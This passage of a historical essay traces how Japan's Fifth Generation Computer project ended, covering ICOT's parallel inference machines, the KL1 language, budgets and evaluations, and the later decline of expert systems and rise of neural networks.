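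**Parallel computers** were probably the most visible success. DARPA backed several designs, including the Connection Machine, which had up to 65,536 simple processors. Computers on this scale proved workable, and laboratories used them for real problems, but they were very hard to program for most purposes. The Connection Machine's maker, Thinking Machines, eventually stopped building hardware. By the end of the 1980s, DARPA was focusing on fast scientific computing and had dropped the goal of machine intelligence.

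Speech recognition produced the longest-lasting commercial results. DARPA had stopped funding it on a large scale in the 1970s after a dispute over whether an earlier programme had met its targets. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the agency returned to the subject in 1984 as part of Strategic Computing and agreed the tests with the researchers in advance. Every year the research groups tested their systems on the same material, and the most successful methods spread quickly. Critics thought this discouraged unusual approaches, but the programme reached its target of a 10,000-word vocabulary. By 1997 Dragon Systems, a small company that had won its first DARPA contract in 1986, was selling a program that could transcribe ordinary continuous speech with a vocabulary of 23,000 words.

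Dragon's founders, James and Janet Baker, relied on statistics, which had little to do with the knowledge-based computing that Feigenbaum had told Congress about. They calculated from examples how likely one word was to follow another and which words best matched the sounds. Many earlier researchers had instead tried to give their programs rules of English and facts about the speaker.

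## How did the Fifth Generation project end?

ICOT built parallel machines that reached the speed in its plan, but Japan's computer companies had little use for them. During the project, ICOT's researchers also had to replace Prolog, which meant giving up part of what had made logic programming attractive. ICOT closed its research centre in March 1995.

### The machines

The project began with a workstation for its own researchers, the Personal Sequential Inference machine (PSI). PSI dates from December 1983, about twenty months after ICOT opened, so the hardware team came close to the eighteen-month schedule that Fuchi had pressed it to meet. The engineers later connected 64 improved PSIs to make a parallel computer, the Multi-PSI. In the final phase they built five models of the Parallel Inference Machine (PIM), of which PIM/p was the largest.

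Most of the figures below come from *言語をつくる* ("Making Languages", 2018), a lecture by Kazunori Ueda, who designed the core of the project's main programming language. The speed of PIM/p comes from ICOT's information sheet *What is PIM?*.

| Machine | Date | Processors | Speed in LIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 1983 | 1 | 35,000 |
| PSI-II | 1986 | 1 | 330,000 to 400,000 |
| Multi-PSI | 1988 | 64 | 5 million |
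| PIM/m | 1992 | 256 | 200 million |
| PIM/p | 1992 | up to 512 | about 250 million |

The project aimed to build a prototype with about 1,000 processors that could perform 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences per second (LIPS). ICOT reached about 1,000 processors only across all five models combined, but the speed was within the target range. Feigenbaum and Shrobe gave a lower speed, 150 million LIPS, which is still above the minimum.

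The PIM/p figure comes from a very easy test called "append", which joins two lists. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (Körner, Leuschel and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard Prolog version, which is two lines long and moves one item at each step. ICOT equated 250 million of these steps with 3.6 billion machine instructions, or about 14 per step, whereas in 1981 JIPDEC had assumed 100 to 1,000 instructions per inference. Part of the difference is that PIM had special instructions for logic programs, each of which did more work than an ordinary one. The planners had probably also imagined harder inferences than joining lists.

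### Why ICOT gave up Prolog

When a rule fails, Prolog goes back and tries another. This is much harder on a parallel machine, because other processors may already have used the failed result and must undo their work too. Some actions, such as printing a page, cannot be undone. Parallel machines can run Prolog, for example by having each processor explore a different alternative, but ICOT wanted a single language for everything, including the operating system.

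Koichi Furukawa led the group that designed this language, KL1. In October 1983 the group invited Keith Clark, Steve Gregory and Ehud Shapiro, who had designed parallel logic languages in Britain and Israel, and argued with them day and night. Shapiro looked at ICOT's draft requirements and said they had "too many good features". In December 1984 Ueda designed a much simpler language, Guarded Horn Clauses, and wrote a prototype in a day and a half. ICOT made it the basis of KL1 in early 1985.

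In this design, every rule has a test called a guard. Once one rule's guard succeeds, the machine commits to that rule and never goes back to try the others.

To see what this loses, suppose that Aiko, from the earlier Prolog example, has another child, Dan, who has no children. If a user asks Prolog for Aiko's grandchild, it may try Dan first, but it then goes back, tries Ben and finds Chie. Here is the same information in the style of KL1:

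```
parent(aiko, C) :- true | C = dan.
parent(aiko, C) :- true | C = ben.
parent(ben, C)  :- true | C = chie.
grandparent(X, Z) :- true | parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
```

The guard is the part before the vertical bar, and here it is always true. When the machine looks for a child of Aiko, it can use either of the first two lines. If it uses the second, it finds Ben and then Chie. If it uses the first, it commits to Dan, finds no child of his, and the program fails, even though Aiko has a grandchild.

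The program also no longer works in reverse in KL1. Prolog can answer `parent(Who, chie)`, which asks for Chie's parent. The KL1 version waits until it receives the parent's name, and waits forever if the name never arrives. This keeps the processors synchronized, because each one holds off until its data arrive. The planners had wanted to build this dataflow idea into the hardware.

KL1 programmers could still search through alternatives, but they had to program the search themselves, for instance by putting Aiko's children in a list and checking each one. This made KL1 good for writing parallel software but less suited to writing down knowledge. ICOT later used KL1 to build a separate language for knowledge, called Quixote. According to Uchida (1994), in *General Report of the FGCS Folow-on Project*, Quixote was so complicated that its speed and stability were unsatisfactory at first.

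### What the machines could do

The most impressive program was MGTP, which proves mathematical theorems. It settled some open problems about quasigroups, whose multiplication tables contain every symbol exactly once in each row and column, like a Sudoku grid without the boxes. Stickel (1992) wrote in *Report on ICOT* that one of these problems took three hours on a PIM with 256 processors and would have taken a month on one processor. Since 256 times three hours is 32 days, the processors must have spent very little time waiting for each other, which is hard to achieve when nobody can predict the shape of the search in advance.

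Other programs compared protein sequences, laid out computer chips and reasoned about criminal law. The legal program, HELIC-II, combined rules from the penal code with past cases to predict possible judgments in a new one. Uchida considered it very successful, but wrote that the ultimate goal of the legal research was "still very far away".

The project delivered much less of what the 1981 plan had promised ordinary users. When ICOT chose which work to continue after 1993, it included no translation, dictation or picture system and left language processing to small university projects. ICOT had studied language, and Furukawa mentions DUALS, a program meant to understand text. But Feigenbaum and Shrobe wrote that the project's applications existed "in demonstration form only". As McCarthy had expected, ICOT also did not produce the general human-like reasoning in the plan.

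### The closing conference and the money

ICOT presented the finished prototype at an international conference in Tokyo in June 1992. *Aim of the Project*, an ICOT handout for the demonstrations, described the machine as "ready to challenge new and larger knowledge processing applications". MITI had extended the project by a year, to March 1993, to evaluate and improve the system, and at the conference it announced a two-year follow-on.

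Kahaner (1993), in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*, reproduced Furukawa's account of the budget:

- about ¥8 billion for the first phase
- ¥22 billion for the second
- ¥21 billion for the first three years of the final phase
- ¥3.6 billion for the extra year

This comes to about ¥54 billion. The follow-on project cost another ¥2.6 billion by Uchida's figures, bringing the total to the commonly cited ¥57 billion or so.

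The yen rose so much during the project that the cost in dollars depends heavily on the exchange rate used. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) converts the first ¥54 billion to $417 million, much more than the $320 million commonly quoted for the whole project. At Ishikawa's rate, MITI spent nearly the $450 million that Feigenbaum and McCorduck had expected from the government. They had also expected the companies to match the government's spending, but according to Furukawa, MITI provided the whole budget.

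The project shrank quickly after its peak. In the 1991 budget year it had 90 researchers at ICOT and 500 people at subcontracting companies. Two years later it had 40 researchers at ICOT and 50 people at subcontractors. About 30 researchers moved to universities, and ICOT arranged to give them some of the parallel inference machines (PIMs). Uchida openly described one purpose of the follow-on project as a "soft-landing".

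The other purpose was to get people to use the software. ICOT put 77 programs on the internet for free in August 1992, but many ran only on its own machines. ICOT therefore wrote KLIC, which translates KL1 programs into C, a language that nearly any computer can run. By late 1994, people at 2,200 sites in 45 countries had downloaded about 12,000 files. About 30 per cent of the downloads went to the United States, so some of the project's benefits were leaving Japan, though the main users were researchers and teachers.

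### Why companies did not adopt the machines

Cheap, ordinary processors had caught up with ICOT's special ones. Uchida reported that KLIC ran at 2 million LIPS on a Sun workstation and 3.7 million on one from Digital Equipment Corporation. Each processor in the largest PIMs ran at 300,000 to 600,000 LIPS on the append test. If the tests were comparable, one ordinary processor was at least three times as fast as one of ICOT's, and the faster workstation came close to the speed of the whole 64-processor Multi-PSI of 1988.

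A full PIM was still far faster than any workstation, but only customers who needed that much computing power for deduction had a reason to buy one. MITI's evaluation committee rated the research highly but concluded that it was too far from the market's needs for companies to sell it within a few years. Feigenbaum and Shrobe wrote that the manufacturers had become disenchanted because the project lacked a steady supply of applications that customers found effective and relied on a language outside the mainstream. A company that bought a PIM would have had to rewrite its software in KL1 and find programmers who knew the language.

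These problems reinforced each other. Without customers, manufacturers had little reason to keep improving a special processor. Makers of ordinary processors could spread the cost of each new design over a huge market, so the gap kept growing. When Ueda revived KLIC in 2016, a single processor core ran it ten times faster than ten cores had twenty years earlier.

### How people judged the project

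ICOT published evaluations by foreign researchers in 1992, many of them favorable. Wolfgang Bibel, a German specialist in automated reasoning, wrote in his *Evaluation Report* that he knew of no other project that had produced parallel software on such a scale. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, thought the most valuable part was the original planning, which brought experts together and gave Japanese industry a shared view of the future. This was limited praise, since the project then spent ten years building machines. Opinion elsewhere was cooler, and *Some Thoughts on the FGCS Project* expressed the hope that "international criticism" would not discourage Japan from risky projects.

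Fuchi, Kowalski, Furukawa, Ueda and three other researchers gave their personal views of the project in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM in March 1993. In an article published in Japan the same month, which Kahaner excerpted, Furukawa said the project's most important achievement was the invention of the programming language Guarded Horn Clauses, because it allowed one group to build hardware for the language while another wrote the software.

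*Logic/Constraint Programming and Concurrency* (Ueda, 2018) describes the project's technical goal as parallel inference, with logic programming as a "working hypothesis" for reaching it. The project did well by that standard and poorly by JIPDEC's table of vocabularies and error rates. Both are fair descriptions of what ICOT was trying to do, but MITI had justified the project by its benefits to society, which parallel inference alone did not provide.

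In his lecture, Ueda argued that it was too early to judge the project's ideas even after 25 years. Some evidence supports him. Ian Foster, an American computer scientist, had written to him that Swift, a language for large parallel computations, was really concurrent logic programming "in another guise". The ideas may outlast the project's machines, but that would not make the machines a success.

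Feigenbaum and Shrobe's verdict is the most telling, because Feigenbaum had predicted that Japan would largely succeed. They praised KL1 as an excellent system and confirmed that the hardware had met its target, but they reported that nobody had put the applications into use. Feigenbaum's forecast of economic power had depended on people using them.

Much later, at a meeting of expert-system pioneers recorded in the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2019), Feigenbaum said that DARPA had long wanted to keep funding artificial intelligence and that the Japanese project was "just the excuse". This agrees with Cooper's account of how DARPA used the threat, although in 1983 Feigenbaum had presented the project as a danger to the country.

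### Japan and the United States in the early 1990s

Roland and Shiman found that the American lead in artificial intelligence and software engineering had grown over the decade. Feigenbaum was less reassuring at the time. He chaired a panel that visited 19 Japanese sites in March 1992 and published its findings in *Knowledge-based systems in Japan* (Feigenbaum, 1993). The panel thought that the United States still led in basic research on expert systems, but that Japan had caught up in applications, relative to the size of its economy, and was adding them faster (Stanford University News Service, *Japan's use of artificial intelligence equals U.S*, 1994).

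Sekisui Heim, a Japanese builder of modular houses, had invested about $3.5 million in expert systems and estimated that they were saving it $8 million a year. Hitachi and Fujitsu sold expert-system software and helped customers use it, while large American computer makers did little of either. Japanese companies therefore adopted knowledge-based computing without waiting for ICOT's machines.

The US Commerce Department's *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* also described a shrinking American lead. It estimated that the United States had over 60 per cent of a world market worth about $900 million in 1993. Yet half of the 34 companies in its survey, and 13 of the 22 universities, said that the lead was eroding and that the country was already behind in some areas. One such area was fuzzy logic, an American-invented method of reasoning with degrees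 of truth, which Japanese firms used in washing machines and camcorders.

Some of this pessimism came from people who wanted more government money. The universities in the survey got about 80 per cent of their research funding from the federal government, and DARPA had helped pay for Feigenbaum's panel. But the findings do not flatly contradict Roland and Shiman, since a country can pull ahead in research while losing ground in everyday use. None of these sources put Japan ahead in the field overall.

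### What became of knowledge-based computing

By 1993 many companies used expert systems, but selling them was a poor business. Four of the main American suppliers of AI software lost $106 million on sales of $473 million between 1988 and 1993, according to the Commerce Department.

Expert systems were expensive to maintain. Feigenbaum told the Computer History Museum meeting that Digital Equipment Corporation spent $2.7 million a year maintaining its famous expert system for configuring customers' computers, because the products kept changing. Corporate computer departments were also reluctant to install anything unfamiliar. When Feigenbaum tried to get IntelliCorp's software into everyday use at Shell, the manager of Shell's systems thought he was crazy to suggest putting Lisp, the language the software needed, on the company's machine.

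The rules were easy for others to copy. In the mid-1980s, engineers from the database company Oracle attended one of Feigenbaum's tutorials and told him by the afternoon coffee break that they could put the method in their own product. Ordinary business software now contains many such rules, for example to decide whether a customer qualifies for a loan. Few people would call this artificial intelligence, and it did not support the separate industry that Feigenbaum had expected.

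The Commerce Department's assessment also predicted that neural networks, which researchers had long neglected, might overtake knowledge-based systems. A neural network adjusts millions or billions of numbers until its output fits a large set of examples, so nobody has to write the rules. MITI was already moving in this direction, since its next ten-year programme, Real World Computing, included neural systems. The prediction was right, although it took much longer than the decade the department expected. In 2026 all the leading AI systems are neural networks.

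Feigenbaum's principle that knowledge matters most has held up fairly well, since these systems absorb enormous amounts of it, although they do not get it from experts who dictate rules. The Japanese planners were right that artificial intelligence would need highly parallel machines, but they chose the wrong operation to speed up. Neural networks need fast arithmetic, which was the focus of Japan's other computer project.

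Logic programming survives as a specialist tool. In 2022, fifty years after the first version of Prolog, Körner and colleagues found many versions still in active development and new ones still appearing. Logic also remains the basis of programs that check mathematical proofs, where every step has to follow from the one before.
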